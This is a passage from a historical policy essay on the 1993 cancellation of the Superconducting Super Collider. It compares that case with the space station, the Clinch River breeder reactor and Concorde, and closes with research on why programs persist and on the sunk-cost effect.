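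The $8.25 billion figure still left out about $1.2 billion in costs, mostly for particle detectors and for running the laboratory before it opened. One internal estimate in 1990 had reached $11.8 billion, but the department dismissed it as misleading. In May 1993, GAO's *Federal Research* put the total above $11 billion.

Efforts to reduce annual spending on the SSC raised its projected total cost. For fiscal 1993, Congress provided $517 million instead of the $650 million requested. The project director said the total cost would rise by $200 million unless Congress made up the $133 million shortfall the next year, because a slower schedule meant paying staff and overheads for longer. The Clinton administration then stretched out construction to reduce the yearly cost, and GAO expected this to add at least another $1.6 billion to the total (AIP's *New GAO Report Examines SSC Cost and Benefits*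 (1993)).

### The missing accounts

Nobody knew precisely how far over budget the SSC was, because its managers had no working system for measuring it. The usual method compares spending with the planned cost of the finished work, called its earned value. GAO's *Super Collider Is Over Budget and Behind Schedule* (1993) gives the example of a plan to dig 10,000 feet of tunnel in a month for $10 million. If the crew digs 7,000 feet for $8 million, the earned value is $7 million, so the tunnel is $3 million worth of work behind schedule and $1 million over budget. A manager who looked only at spending would think the project had saved $2 million.

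The SSC's contractor, a consortium of universities, had agreed in 1989 to set up a system for tracking cost and schedule but gave it low priority. GAO expected no reliable results before July 1993. The contractor's own accounts showed a net saving of $2.1 million, but including the known cost increases would have turned this into a deficit of $19.9 million. The company in charge of tunnels and buildings had a working system, which showed that its work was 51 percent over budget and 19 percent behind schedule. On that trend, the company would exceed its $1.25 billion budget by about $630 million. The Department of Energy objected that trends so early in a project were unreliable.

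Some of the trouble came from staffing a new laboratory in a hurry. Many senior physicists would not move to Texas. The project hired engineers from the shrinking defense industry, who were used to strict cost controls and clashed with physicists who were not. By 1992 a new project manager was getting the system to work, but the SSC already had a bad reputation in Congress. The accounting disputes were often over small sums. Senator Malcolm Wallop of Wyoming, a supporter, said that small amounts spent on scandalous things were about the only part of the program his colleagues could understand.

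### The foreign money that did not come

The $8.25 billion estimate assumed that other countries would contribute $1.7 billion. Webre had warned in 1988 that the expected contributions exceeded what other countries then spent on high-energy physics. Europe had its own collider to pay for. By 1991 only India had made a pledge, of $50 million.

American officials had also made the SSC unattractive to foreign partners. The day after Reagan approved it in 1987, Energy Secretary John Herrington called it "an American project", while his department planned to ask other countries for as much money as possible. Those countries would be paying to restore American leadership and would have no say in the design, which was already settled.

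That left Japan, from which officials hoped for as much as $1 billion. Bush's advisers suggested that he raise the subject during his visit to Japan in early 1992, but he did not. In early 1993 Clinton's energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, drafted a letter for him to send to Prime Minister Kiichi Miyazawa asking for the money. The National Security Council objected strongly, because the letter might suggest that the United States cared more about the SSC than about Japanese aid to Russia, and Clinton never sent it. Riordan found the White House memoranda about the letter in Clinton's presidential library. By then the Energy Department was confident of only about $400 million from abroad, so Congress would have to provide the other $1.3 billion.

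### How the House changed its mind

In 1989 the House voted 330 to 93 against removing the SSC's construction money, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 101st Congress > House > Vote 108* (Riordan gives 331 to 92). In 1992 the House voted to end the program. It then reversed that decision, according to AIP's *House Passes SSC Funding Bill; SSC Opponents Outraged* (1992).

| Date | Chamber | For the SSC | Against the SSC | Source |
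|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 28, 1989 | House | 330 | 93 | Voteview |
| May 2, 1990 | House | 309 | 109 | Voteview |
| July 10, 1991 | Senate | 62 | 37 | Voteview |
| June 17, 1992 | House | 181 | 232 | Voteview |
| August 3, 1992 | Senate | 62 | 32 | Voteview |
| September 17, 1992 | House (whole spending bill) | 245 | 143 | AIP |
| June 24, 1993 | House | 141 | 280 | Voteview |
| September 30, 1993 | Senate | 57 | 42 | Voteview |
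| October 19, 1993 | House | 143 | 282 | Voteview |

AIP's bulletins from the summer of 1993 give the June vote as 280 to 150. By either count, the majority against the SSC was far larger than in 1992.

The decisive change came between May 1990 and June 1992, when the cost estimate rose to $8.25 billion, the economy went into recession, and a fall 1990 budget agreement made all nondefense programs compete for a limited sum. Howard Wolpe, a Michigan congressman who led hearings on the SSC, said that every dollar it received was now unavailable for schools or the environment.

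The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. According to Raddick, speakers at a later physics meeting noted that Congress no longer funded basic research to compete with the Soviets, so physicists needed other reasons to justify it. Philip Anderson, a physicist at Princeton, and other scientists told Congress and the newspapers that the SSC would take money from smaller projects. David Goldston, who had worked for one of the SSC's main opponents in the House, told the same meeting that physicists with this worry had influenced Congress.

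The SSC's supporters won by 237 votes in 1989, when Texas had already been chosen as the site. Losing the site competition may have turned some states against the project, but it is at most a partial explanation for the loss of support. Contracts did little to keep other states' support. By 1991 the project had awarded 8,500 contracts to researchers and universities in 43 states, but they averaged only about $12,000 each.

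The 1992 elections brought into Congress many members who had promised to cut spending. AIP's *Looking Back* (1993) reports that 81 of the 113 freshmen who voted (72 percent) opposed the SSC in the key House vote. If AIP meant the October vote, about 64 percent of longer-serving members also opposed it, and the SSC would still have lost 201 to 111 without the freshmen.

House members who changed sides matter more in explaining the cancellation. Science magazine polled those who had switched between the votes of June 1992 and June 1993. Most still approved of the project but saw their vote as a necessary attack on the deficit, according to a summary of *A senate victory would turn the tide after house defeat*.

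The floor debate was similar. Jim Slattery of Kansas, who wrote the amendment to end the program, told the House that the vote was about money, and that members would not have to worry so much about such things without a $300 billion deficit. Fred Upton of Michigan called the SSC "a want, not a need" (AIP's *Selections from House Debate on Superconducting Super Collider Funding* (1993)). In October Sherwood Boehlert of New York, who led the opposition with Slattery, said that the SSC was good science but not affordable science. Such praise was easy to give, and some members may have offered it to avoid seeming hostile to science. But opponents did not have to show that the SSC was dangerous or scientifically worthless to defeat it.

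### The fight over the conference committee

The House and Senate settle differences over a spending bill in a conference committee, whose members usually come from the committees that wrote the bill. In 1992 those members, who supported the SSC, restored its funding. The House then had to accept the result or reject an entire bill for energy and water projects, and it accepted.

To prevent a repeat, SSC opponents Slattery and Boehlert and 115 colleagues asked Speaker Thomas Foley in August 1993 to appoint some of them to the conference committee. By early October Foley was expected to refuse, and all nine House conferees backed the SSC (AIP's *Battle Over SSC in House Heating Up* (1993)). The conferees then approved the full $640 million Clinton had requested.

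When the bill returned to the House on October 19, the SSC's supporters tried to avoid a direct vote on the project. John Myers of Indiana, who had switched to supporting the supersonic transport in 1971, moved to send the bill back for unspecified further work. His motion failed, 159 to 264. Slattery then moved to send it back with instructions to end the SSC, and his motion passed, 282 to 143. Senator Bennett Johnston of Louisiana, the program's chief defender, said that the House "was wrong, but they have a right to be wrong" (AIP's *Back to the Precipice* (1993)).

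Two days later the conferees gave in. They kept the $640 million in the bill but restricted it to shutting the project down, so the cancellation saved no money that year.

The American Institute of Physics thought the conferees might have lost a last chance of compromise by excluding their opponents and funding the SSC in full. The dispute probably made some members angrier, but the October vote was almost the same as June's. The dispute seems to have mattered mainly because it led opponents to organize for a vote that the conferees could not avoid.

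Clinton supported the SSC but did not fight hard for it. He was busy with health care and a trade agreement, and both Texas senators were Republicans who had attacked his economic plan. One of them, Kay Bailey Hutchison, complained that he had not tried to help. But to save the project, he would have had to change about 70 votes in the House. The House had first voted to end the SSC while Bush was president, though he called Texas home and was one of the project's strongest supporters.

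### Was it too large for one nation?

The people who worked on the SSC still disagree about why it was cancelled. Thomas Kirk, who helped close it down, blamed poor management more than cost, since other large physics projects had doubled in price and survived. He said its managers changed too often, and the one in charge of designing the low-temperature magnets had no experience with magnets or cryogenics. Goldston thought the rising estimates mattered because they made the project look out of control just when Congress wanted something to cut. These accounts are fairly compatible, because poor management both raised the cost and made every later estimate hard to believe.

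Riordan argues that the SSC was too large and expensive for any one country to pursue mainly on its own. He borrows a phrase from Panofsky, who wondered afterwards whether it had been "a bridge too far". On this view, the SSC needed foreign partners from the start but could not get them because its whole purpose was to put the United States ahead of them.

The United States could have afforded the SSC. Robert Livingston of Louisiana pointed out in the 1993 debate that the National Institutes of Health received $10 billion to $11 billion a year, about what the collider would cost over more than a decade. Congress also kept the more expensive space station, which survived in the House by one vote that week.

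Riordan's political explanation is more convincing than his argument about national wealth. The United States had only about 2,200 active high-energy physicists, about 3 percent of its researchers in basic science. Even at the early cost estimate, the SSC would have taken 7 percent of all federal spending on basic research for five years. Such a small group needed allies, but the ones it found, including Texas politicians and defense contractors, made the program look like a jobs scheme for one state.

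I would be cautious about Riordan's suggestion that a billion dollars from Japan might have kept the SSC alive.

A foreign contribution would have covered less than a tenth of the cost, and most of the members of Congress who switched sides had been thinking about the deficit. A signed agreement might have helped more than the money, because Congress would then have had to break a promise to an ally to cancel the project.

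### How CERN's collider survived its own overruns

The LHC also went over budget. Its estimated cost rose from 2.8 billion Swiss francs in 1996 to more than 4.3 billion in 2009. With labor and donated equipment included, the total was close to $10 billion. In September 2008 dozens of its magnets failed, causing a long delay. CERN finished it anyway and found the Higgs boson in 2012, with the machine running at about half its design energy.

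Some of the difference was technical. CERN already had the 17-mile tunnel and a staff who had worked together for years, and one physicist, Lyn Evans, managed the project throughout. But the LHC was also governed differently. CERN's governing council represents the science ministries of its member countries and generally decides by consensus. The council dealt with a large cost overrun in 2001. No legislature voted each year on whether to continue the LHC, and none could summon its managers to testify under oath, as a House subcommittee did with the SSC's director.

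Before the council approved the LHC in 1996, CERN had to obtain commitments from non-member countries, including Japan, Russia and the United States, because money was short. It also had to satisfy ministries that were worried about other sciences. By then, more than 20 nations had promised support (Riordan, Hoddeson and Kolb).

The same council arrangements that could protect the LHC from one bad budget year would also have made it harder to stop for a good reason. If one government had concluded in 2001 that the machine was a waste of money, or even dangerous, it would have had to persuade the other members to end the project or withdraw its own support while they carried on. The need for consensus makes a joint project difficult to start and, once the partners have committed, difficult to end.

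Competition from the LHC, the SSC's closest foreign counterpart, did little to save the SSC. In the 1980s European progress had been a reason to build the SSC, but by 1993 opponents could argue that Americans should join the LHC instead and save billions. Webre had set out this option in 1988 and put the American share at $600 million to $1 billion. The LHC gave members of Congress a cheaper way to keep Americans in the field, though it was not yet a true substitute, since CERN had not approved it and it would reach only about a third of the SSC's energy. Losing the race also carried no military risk. GAO reported in May 1993 that the SSC would bring no direct benefit to national security.

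### Why budget pressure was decisive this time

The deficit, the missing foreign money and the complaints of other scientists all existed by 1989, when the House supported the SSC by more than three to one, so none of them alone explains the timing of the cancellation. Before the House turned against the program in 1992, its price rose, new budget rules took effect and the Cold War ended. The House rejected it by a larger margin in 1993, after an estimate put the cost at more than $11 billion and GAO reported on the program's accounts.

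The SSC would probably have survived at its original price, or in a year when Congress was not looking for cuts. The LHC's survival suggests that a project can withstand an overrun when no one votes on it every year. Budget pressure therefore explains this cancellation better than it explains the end of the nuclear aircraft or biological weapons programs. The SSC's yearly request was only about 0.2 percent of the deficit, but its own spokesman said that it had become a symbol of deficit cutting.

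The findings that damaged the collider were about cost and bookkeeping. Evidence of harm played no part in the cancellation, and the physics was as promising in 1993 as it had been in 1989. Leaders had little influence on the outcome. Reagan, Bush and Clinton all supported the collider, and although Slattery and Boehlert organized the opposition well, they had a large majority to work with.

The money already spent did not protect the SSC either. GAO's *Federal Research* (April 1992) predicted that Congress would become more likely to continue the project as its investment grew, even if costs rose and other countries did not help. Two months later, the House voted to end the program. By October 1993, the federal government and Texas had spent about $2 billion, but finishing would take roughly another $9 billion, far more than the 1987 estimate of $5.3 billion for the whole project.

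### What the cancellation cost American physics

In March 1994 the Energy Department estimated that closing the project would cost $568 million, not counting the $539 million refund Texas demanded (GAO, *Federal Research*, 1994). About half of the SSC's scientists left physics, according to a 1994 survey by *Science*, and some went to work in finance.

High-energy physics continued, with its center in Europe. American physicists worked on the LHC, and the United States helped pay for it. In *Tunnel Visions*, a review of the history by Riordan and his co-authors, Dylla (2016) judged that the field had still not fully recovered in the United States. Riordan thinks a smaller collider at Fermilab could have found the Higgs years before CERN did. He has the benefit of hindsight, since nobody knew how light the particle was when physicists chose 40 TeV for the Super Collider.

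## Programs that survived attempts to stop them

The supersonic transport and the Super Collider cost far more than their sponsors had promised, and, like the nuclear aircraft, they had well-informed critics for years. Plenty of programs that carry on also overrun and attract critics, so studying halted programs alone cannot show whether overruns or criticism make a halt more likely.

Suppose a government has 100 large technology programs, 80 of which go over budget, and it halts 10. If 8 of the halted programs went over budget, so did 72 of the 90 survivors. The rate is 80% in both groups, so overruns would not help predict which programs the government halts, though they might look like the cause to someone who examined only the halted ones.

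Nobody has a full list of government technology programs and the pressures on each, so the next best approach is to study programs that were nearly halted but continued, such as the US space station, the Clinch River breeder reactor and Concorde. If one of these programs faced the same pressure as a halted program, its survival shows that the pressure was not enough by itself to cause a halt. The pressure may still have mattered, because the surviving program may have had some protection that the halted programs lacked.

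### The space station's one-vote escape

On June 23, 1993, the House rejected an amendment to end the space station by 216 to 215. The next day it voted 280 to 150 to end the collider (AIP, *House Votes Against SSC and For Space Station*, 1993).

| | Space station | Super Collider |
|---|---|---|
| First cost estimate | $8 billion | $4.4 billion |
| Estimate by GAO in May 1993 | $43 billion, plus at least $78 billion more through 2027 | More than $11 billion |
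| Spent by 1993 | $11.2 billion | About $2 billion |
| Foreign partners | Europe, Canada and Japan, by formal agreement | No major partner |
| House votes to continue, June 1993 | 216 | 150 |

President Reagan announced NASA's space station in January 1984 and invited other countries to join. NASA expected to finish it within ten years. Rising costs forced repeated redesigns, and by 1993 NASA had built little hardware and launched none, according to the congressional researcher Marcia Smith (*NASA's Space Station Program*, 2001).

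The early and late estimates cover different things. NASA's $8 billion estimate, for example, left out shuttle launches, which later totals for the same design included. GAO's *Space Station* gives a fairer comparison, showing growth from $8 billion to $12.3 billion in constant 1984 dollars by fiscal 1991, for a station that could do less. Two years later, GAO's *Space Station* (1993) concluded that NASA's then-current estimate of $31.3 billion was nearly $12 billion too low. The collider's price had roughly doubled. It is hard to say which program had the worse record, but the station was much more expensive.

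The arguments against the space station and the collider were also alike. In the debate printed in the Congressional Record's *House of Representatives* (1993), Dick Zimmer of New Jersey said that the station was depriving the rest of the space program of money, and that NASA had switched off a working satellite at Venus for lack of funds. Physicists had made the same complaint about the collider. Zimmer also quoted a White House briefing from the week before, at which officials could not say which orbit the redesigned station would use, a choice worth $400 million, and one official did not know who would decide.

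Jobs are the usual explanation for the different results. The collider had sent contracts to 43 states, but most were tiny. The station supported more than 4,000 workers in California alone, and the delegations from Alabama, Florida and Texas backed it almost unanimously, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House OKs Space Station by 1 Vote* (1993). A spokesman for the collider told AIP that his project was big enough to be visible but, unlike the station, did not support enough jobs to outweigh the case for ending it. Handberg (2001) similarly argues in *Congress, Constituency, And Jobs* that a spending cap kept Congress from funding everything, and that NASA had spread its contracts widely while the collider looked like a Texas project.

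This is probably right, but jobs did not decide every vote. Eighteen of California's 52 members voted to end the station. One of them, Anthony Beilenson, said that many station workers lived in his district but that he still thought the station was an unwise use of taxes.

The White House also worked much harder for the station. In February, President Clinton had told NASA to cut the station's cost over the next five years from $14.4 billion to no more than $9 billion. Even NASA's cheapest design exceeded that limit, but he went ahead anyway. In the 36 hours before the vote, NASA's administrator, Daniel Goldin, made more than 100 calls to wavering members, and Vice President Gore went to the Capitol to persuade others. The station survived by one vote, so those efforts almost certainly saved it that day. Clinton did nothing comparable for the collider, though he would have needed about 70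 more votes there.

The redesign may have helped the station survive. NASA could drop parts of the station without abandoning it, so Clinton could offer members of Congress a cheaper version that let them vote to save money and still support the space program. The collider's designers, by contrast, had refused to lower its energy because they feared missing the particle they were looking for.

Concern for foreign partners explains the June vote less well than it first appears to. Europe, Canada and Japan had joined in 1988, and ending the station would have broken an agreement with them. But its defenders spent much of the debate warning about foreign rivals. Newt Gingrich of Georgia said the vote was about leaving the future to Japan, Europe, Russia and China, even though Japan and Europe were building laboratories for the American station.

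Russia's entry cannot explain the June vote, because the Clinton administration did not announce it until September 2. The House voted on the station again on June 28, rejecting another amendment by 220 to 196, a margin that surprised observers (AIP's *House Approves Space Station Funding; Outlook on SSC, NSF* (1993)). Louis Stokes of Ohio, who chaired the subcommittee in charge of NASA's funding, made his support conditional on changes in the station's management, according to AIP's *Excerpts from House Debate on Space Station Appropriations* (1993).

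The space station was still at risk after the agreement with Russia. Later in September, the Senate voted 59 to 40 to keep it (Los Angeles Times, *Senate Kills Bid to Halt U.S.-Russia Space Station*), which Smith notes was the closest of the eight Senate votes on the station. Support recovered the following June, when the House margin grew to 123 votes. AIP (1994) credited the redesign, the cost-cutting and the agreement with Russia.

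The partnership with Russia gave the space station a new purpose. The administration wanted Russia to follow international limits on missile exports, and it announced Russia's promise to do so at the same time as the partnership. Voting against the station then also meant voting against that agreement. The partnership also made the station depend on a government that was short of money, and Russia's late delivery of the crew quarters delayed assembly by 19 months.

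Congress voted 22 times between 1991 and 2000 on whether to end the space station, and kept it each time. In 2000 it instead capped development costs at $25 billion. Within months, NASA reported that costs would grow by up to another $4 billion, which would exceed the cap.

Any number of small things could have reversed a one-vote result, but the gap of 66 votes between the station and the collider needs a better explanation. Budget pressure alone does not explain it, since the same House was under the same pressure on both days. The collider also had a narrower constituency, a president who did little for it and no partners to offend. The two votes are not enough to determine how much each of these mattered, but they narrow the earlier finding, because the program that budget pressure ended had few other defenses.

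### Clinch River, which outlasted the president who opposed it

A breeder reactor makes more fuel than it uses. Its core sits inside a blanket of uranium-238, the common form of uranium, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. Fast neutrons from the core turn some of the blanket into plutonium, and a separate plant extracts the plutonium for use as fuel. This would make the world's uranium last much longer, but plutonium can also be used to make nuclear weapons.

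In the early 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission expected the United States to have 1,000 reactors by 2000 and feared they would run out of cheap uranium. It planned a demonstration breeder reactor on the Clinch River in Tennessee for $400 million, of which electric utilities promised $257 million. Nixon took up the project just as he was losing the supersonic transport program. *The Rise and Demise of the Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (Sokolski, 2019) reports that he asked the Commission's chairman whether the reactor would be another supersonic transport. The chairman assured him it would not, and Nixon said they were going ahead anyway.

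The case for the Clinch River plant collapsed within a few years. The economist Linda Cohen told Michaud, in *Linda R. Cohen, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*, that planners had assumed electricity use would grow fast, uranium would be scarce and the market for ordinary reactors would boom, but that by 1975 none of these assumptions still held. Congress kept funding the plant for another eight years.

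President Carter tried to stop the Clinch River breeder reactor in 1977. He feared that commercial use of plutonium would help other countries build bombs, and he thought the plant was a waste of money. He vetoed a bill that authorized money for the reactor, and he left it out of his budget. But supporters in the Senate, led by Henry Jackson of Washington and Howard Baker of Tennessee, obtained an opinion from the General Accounting Office that ending the project would be "substantially inconsistent" with its original authorization (The Harvard Crimson's *Breeder Politics*). One senator called the project "self-authorizing", meaning that Carter could not end it by leaving it out of a budget and would need a law that specifically ended it.

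Congress did not pass a law ending the Clinch River breeder reactor project. President Carter kept arguing against it, and in *Clinch River Breeder Reactor Statement* he called it "a shameful waste" and said that ending it would save $1.5 billion. The project had still not been cancelled when he left office in 1981. The new Reagan administration supported it, as did Howard Baker, who was now the Senate majority leader.

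Two years later the Senate ended it. The votes had been close for some time:

| Senate vote | For Clinch River | Against Clinch River |
|---|---|---|
| 1981, on halving its money | 48 | 46 |
| 1982, on restoring money the House had removed | 49 | 48 |
| October 26, 1983, on new construction money | 40 | 56 |

The first two counts come from the League of Conservation Voters' 1981 and 1982 scorecards, both titled *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor*, and the last comes from another of the group's scorecards with the same title.

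Henry Sokolski, who worked against the project in Washington, gives much of the credit to conservatives. In 1981 he was at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group that had promoted the reactor. He asked its research director why Heritage was supporting an expensive public works project in the home state of Baker, whom Heritage disliked. Heritage changed sides within days, and other conservative groups followed. Until then, the reactor's supporters had been pro-nuclear Republicans and a few Democrats won over by trading favors. Now environmentalists who feared plutonium and conservatives who objected to the subsidy were working together against it.

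Sokolski was describing his own success nearly forty years later, and the votes suggest that the conservative switch was not enough to stop Clinch River. The project survived in 1981 and 1982 and did not lose until 1983, when the margin was 16 votes, so something that happened in between probably mattered more.

The most likely candidate is the dispute over who would pay. By then the estimated cost was about 20 times the original estimate, and industry's share had fallen from more than half to 3 percent. To rescue the project, the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed $2.5 billion for construction, including $1 billion from private investors. But the government would guarantee the investors' money, and the Congressional Budget Office reported shortly before the vote that the guarantees would only raise the final cost. Investors wanted the government to carry the risk, so the plan did not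 show the market confidence in breeders that it was supposed to show.

Safety evidence may also have changed some votes. The Energy Department had filmed a test in which liquid sodium, the reactor's coolant, made concrete explode on contact. Fixing the problem would have meant lining the containment building with steel, at an added cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. An anonymous aide to a senator who supported the project told Sokolski that several members changed their votes after hearing of the film. It is unclear whether the film was shown before the 1982 vote or the 1983 one.

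The nuclear industry was also divided. An executive of Combustion Engineering, which made ordinary reactors, secretly helped the opposition because he thought subsidies for breeders would lead to the whole industry being nationalized.

After the Senate vote, the Energy Department asked whether it could lawfully close the project. The Comptroller General's *Propriety of Energy Department's terminating the Clinch River Breeder Reactor Project* (1983) concluded that it could. The project's contracts allowed termination if there was too little money to continue, and Congress had provided none for 1984. The same office had ruled the other way under Carter, when Congress was still funding the project.

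The fate of the Clinch River reactor is hard to explain mainly by what presidents wanted. Carter tried for four years to end the project and failed, and it was cancelled under Reagan, who supported it. Evidence that the reactor no longer made economic sense was not enough to stop it either, since that was already clear by 1975. Carter's argument about proliferation persuaded too few members of Congress, though it helped keep environmental groups campaigning against the project. Budget pressure finally ended it, but only after a new financing plan had forced senators to vote on the full cost and the project had lost some of its natural supporters.

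The delay also did harm beyond the money spent. Cohen said that Clinch River's growing cost squeezed out smaller breeder research projects, so the country lost work that would have been useful if it ever wanted the technology.

### Concorde and the treaty without an exit

In October 1964 a new Labour government took office in Britain, found a large balance-of-payments deficit, and decided to cancel Concorde. The program survived, even though public money was tight and its commercial prospects were weak.

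Britain and France had agreed in November 1962 to build Concorde together. The agreement became more ambitious as officials drafted it. In July it covered only further studies, with British spending limited to £50,000. By early November it covered designing an aircraft, and by the end of the month, designing and producing one. A British cabinet committee had reached no conclusion about whether to go ahead. Its chairman, R. A. Butler, reportedly told his colleagues, "I think you will do it, and I think you will rue it." A former official who heard the discussion remembered that Prime Minister Harold Macmillan settled it by refusing to let de Gaulle build the aircraft alone. This account comes from a 1998 seminar of people who had worked on the program, published in *Concorde* (Owen, 2002).

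The treaty is about two pages long in English. Under its seven articles, the two governments would equally share the work, the cost and the proceeds of sales for the project as a whole (UK Government's *Agreement regarding the Development and Production of a Civil Supersonic Transport Aircraft* (1963)). No article covers how either country could leave, what would happen if costs rose, or when the two should stop and reconsider. In 1973 a British minister confirmed to Parliament that the treaty still had no break clause (Hansard (1973)).

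In *La coopération aéronautique franco-britannique*, the French lawyer Touscoz (1965) drew attention to the phrase "the project as a whole". Neither country was responsible for a separate part that it could finish or abandon alone. The French were to build 60 percent of the airframe and the British 60 percent of the engine. France had no engine of its own that could power a supersonic airliner, so if Britain left, France would lose British work on the engine as well as British money.

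The Labour government announced its wish to "re-examine urgently" the Concorde project ten days after taking office, in a paper on the economy. Roy Jenkins, the new minister of aviation, had learned of the plan on his third day in the job. He had doubts about Concorde but thought it foolish to tell the French without consulting them first. The cabinet overruled him and then sent him to Paris to explain.

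France did not rule out suing Britain if it cancelled Concorde, though it made no open threat. The British government's law officers advised that Britain would lose at the International Court of Justice and might have to pay about £200 million, more than twice its half of the original development estimate. *A Treaty too Far?* (Johnman and Lynch, 2002) describes the argument that followed in London, that cancelling would probably cost more than continuing. Roy Jenkins, the aviation minister, also worried about the political damage, because he thought opponents would spend years naming useful things the £200 million could have bought.

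In November 1964, Roy Jenkins, Britain's Minister of Aviation, told the House of Commons that he hoped for an amicable arrangement with France over Concorde (Hansard, 1964). He had given his colleagues five options, ranging from breaking the treaty with France to building only two prototypes. On January 20, 1965, he announced that Britain still had doubts about the finances but would stand by its treaty obligations.

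France might not have sued. Jenkins later heard from highly placed people, but could not verify, that the French government's third note of protest was its last attempt and that it would have let the project die if Britain had persisted. He believed Britain could have arranged "a quiet funeral" by approaching France privately at the start. Handel Davies, an engineer who had been at the Paris talks and knew the French officials well, thought they would have gone to court. Jenkins replied that French ministers, particularly the finance minister, might have taken a different view. If Jenkins was right, the British announcement saved Concorde by making the project a matter of honor for France, which had shared Britain's doubts about it.

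The best evidence that the Concorde treaty mattered is that the same government cancelled three all-British aircraft projects in 1965, when no foreign government could sue. It first cancelled two advanced military aircraft that were still at an early stage, and then the TSR-2, a bomber much further along. The comparison is imperfect because Jenkins remembered the coming cancellations as one of the reasons for sparing Concorde. Even so, the cabinet probably would not have kept the airliner in January 1965 if Britain had owned all of it.

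The claim that the penalty for leaving would exceed the cost of staying relied on an estimate of the remaining cost that was far too low. The total for both countries rose from about £170 million in 1962 to more than £1,700 million, of which British taxpayers paid about £880 million. Inflation and devaluation account for part of the increase, but Britain's share was probably still well above £200 million in 1964 prices. The TSR-2's cancellation also added to the increase, because the two aircraft used versions of the same engine and Concorde then had to bear the whole cost of developing it.

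Concorde sold poorly. In 1962 ministers heard that Britain and France might sell substantially fewer than 170 aircraft. By 1967, 16 airlines had reserved places in the queue for 74, but the head of the British manufacturer called these reservations "phoney orders". Pan American dropped its own in January 1973, and the rest of the market followed. The two countries built 16 production aircraft and in effect gave away 14 of them, seven each to British Airways and Air France. With the purchase price written off, the airlines later ran them at an operating profit.

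The treaty between Britain and France explains why Concorde survived in 1965 better than it explains why the program survived later. When a member of Parliament asked whether the government would seek a right to leave on three months' notice, the minister answered only "No" (Hansard's *Anglo-French Concorde Agreement*). But in 1968 the two governments agreed on what would count as a fundamental change in circumstances, which could have released them both from the treaty. By early 1974 a joint committee of officials had concluded that such a change had occurred, because the market had virtually disappeared. That July the two governments nevertheless decided to complete the 16 aircraft already under way, but not to build any more.

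By 1974, Concorde had been flying for five years, and most of the development money had been spent. Tony Benn, the British minister responsible for the project, strongly defended it, and his constituents in Bristol were building it. The treaty with France had created a legal obstacle to cancelling the program when that would have saved the most money, and by the time of Benn's defense there were ordinary reasons to finish it.

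A parliamentary committee that reviewed Concorde in 1973 criticized the decision to take the program to completion in a single stage, with no points at which Britain could have withdrawn. Break points would have let the two governments reconsider without either breaking its word, though they would not have guaranteed a halt. Joint ownership kept Concorde going despite budget pressure, unfavorable evidence and opposition from leaders, at least as long as one partner insisted on continuing.

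### Why programs persist

Political scientists and economists have looked for more general reasons why programs survive. *The Technology Pork Barrel*, by Cohen, Noll and Banks, studies six federal programs meant to produce commercial technology: the supersonic transport, communications satellites, the space shuttle, the breeder reactor, solar cells and synthetic fuels. The six had different fates, so studying them together avoids the worst of the selection problem.

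Only the satellites clearly repaid the public's money, though Cohen also counted solar cells as a technical success. She told Michaud that a research program is a way of finding out whether something works. She called the other four programs failures because officials did not change them after discouraging results, not because they lost money. She attributed this largely to the constituencies that big programs create. A big demonstration plant provides jobs and contracts long before anyone knows whether the technology works, and Clinch River had subcontractors all over the country. Researchers also notice that small projects are easy to cut, so a laboratory that wants a stable income has a reason to propose one too large to stop.

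Six programs are too few to measure how strong this effect is, and Congress ended two of them, the supersonic transport and Clinch River, even though both provided jobs. Jobs seem to delay a halt more reliably than they prevent one.

Eugene Bardach, a political scientist at Berkeley, thought governments seldom end policies because legislators dislike admitting mistakes, hesitate to damage an organization that works, and gain little politically from ending something ("Policy Termination as a Political Process," 1976). He distinguished among opponents, who think a policy is wrong; economizers, who want to free up its money; and reformers, who want to replace it with something better. The Clinch River reactor project ended when opponents and economizers joined forces. Bardach also expected endings to be easier after a change of administration, when people had lost faith in the ideas behind a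 policy, or when the government softened the losses for those affected. Nixon softened the losses in this way when he converted the biological weapons laboratories to civilian research.

In work published in 1978, Peter deLeon, then at the RAND Corporation, added legal obstacles and the high cost of starting a replacement to the list of reasons programs are hard to end. He later argued that values and ideology usually influence governments' decisions to end a program more than formal evaluations do. The history of Clinch River between 1975 and 1983 supports him on evaluations, though cost seems to have mattered more there than he would have predicted. Both men reasoned from cases and did not test their lists on a large sample.

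Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) found that 148 of 175 federal organizations that existed in 1923 still existed in 1973. David Lewis's "The Politics of Agency Termination" (2002) found that 62 percent of agencies created after 1946 had ended by 1997. Kaufman's method makes government look more permanent than it is because it misses organizations that began after 1923 and closed before 1973, and young agencies are the most likely to close. Both studies cover agencies rather than programs, and no comparable count exists for large technology projects.

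### Experiments on throwing good money after bad

Psychologists have studied whether people who start a project find it harder than others do to stop it. In "Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy" (1976), Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play the financial manager of a struggling company. Half chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research, and the other half learned that a predecessor had made the choice. Staw then told each student that the chosen division had since done well or badly, and asked them to divide another $20 million between the two divisions.

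Students who had made the first choice, and learned that it had gone badly, gave that division another $13 million or so. The other three groups gave around $9 million on average. Staw concluded that people put more into a failing project partly to justify their own earlier decision, a pattern known as escalation of commitment.

Later results are mixed. Staw and Frederick Fox repeated the exercise over several rounds in 1977 and found that the extra commitment did not last. J. Scott Armstrong and colleagues, in "Escalation Bias" (1993), made seven comparisons with 365 subjects and found little sign of the effect. But in 2012 Dustin Sleesman and colleagues pooled some 35 years of research and found that personal responsibility and past spending both tend to increase commitment.

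The simpler claim, that past spending influences people even when they had no part in the first decision, has somewhat better support. In 1985 Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked people whether a company should spend a last $1 million on an aircraft invisible to radar after a competitor had brought out a better one. Eighty-five percent said yes when the company had already spent $9 million on the project, compared with 17 percent when it had spent nothing. A large replication project led by Richard Klein (2014) tested a milder version, asking whether people would go to a football game in freezing weather if they had paid for the ticket. The project again found the effect across 36 samples, though it was small.

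None of these subjects was spending real public money or had to answer to voters or contractors. The closest evidence from real institutions is a study by Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput (1997) of 132 California banks over nine years. Banks whose senior managers had changed were more likely to write off bad loans. This fits the idea that people find it easier to abandon a predecessor's decision than their own, though the bad loans may have been the reason the managers changed.

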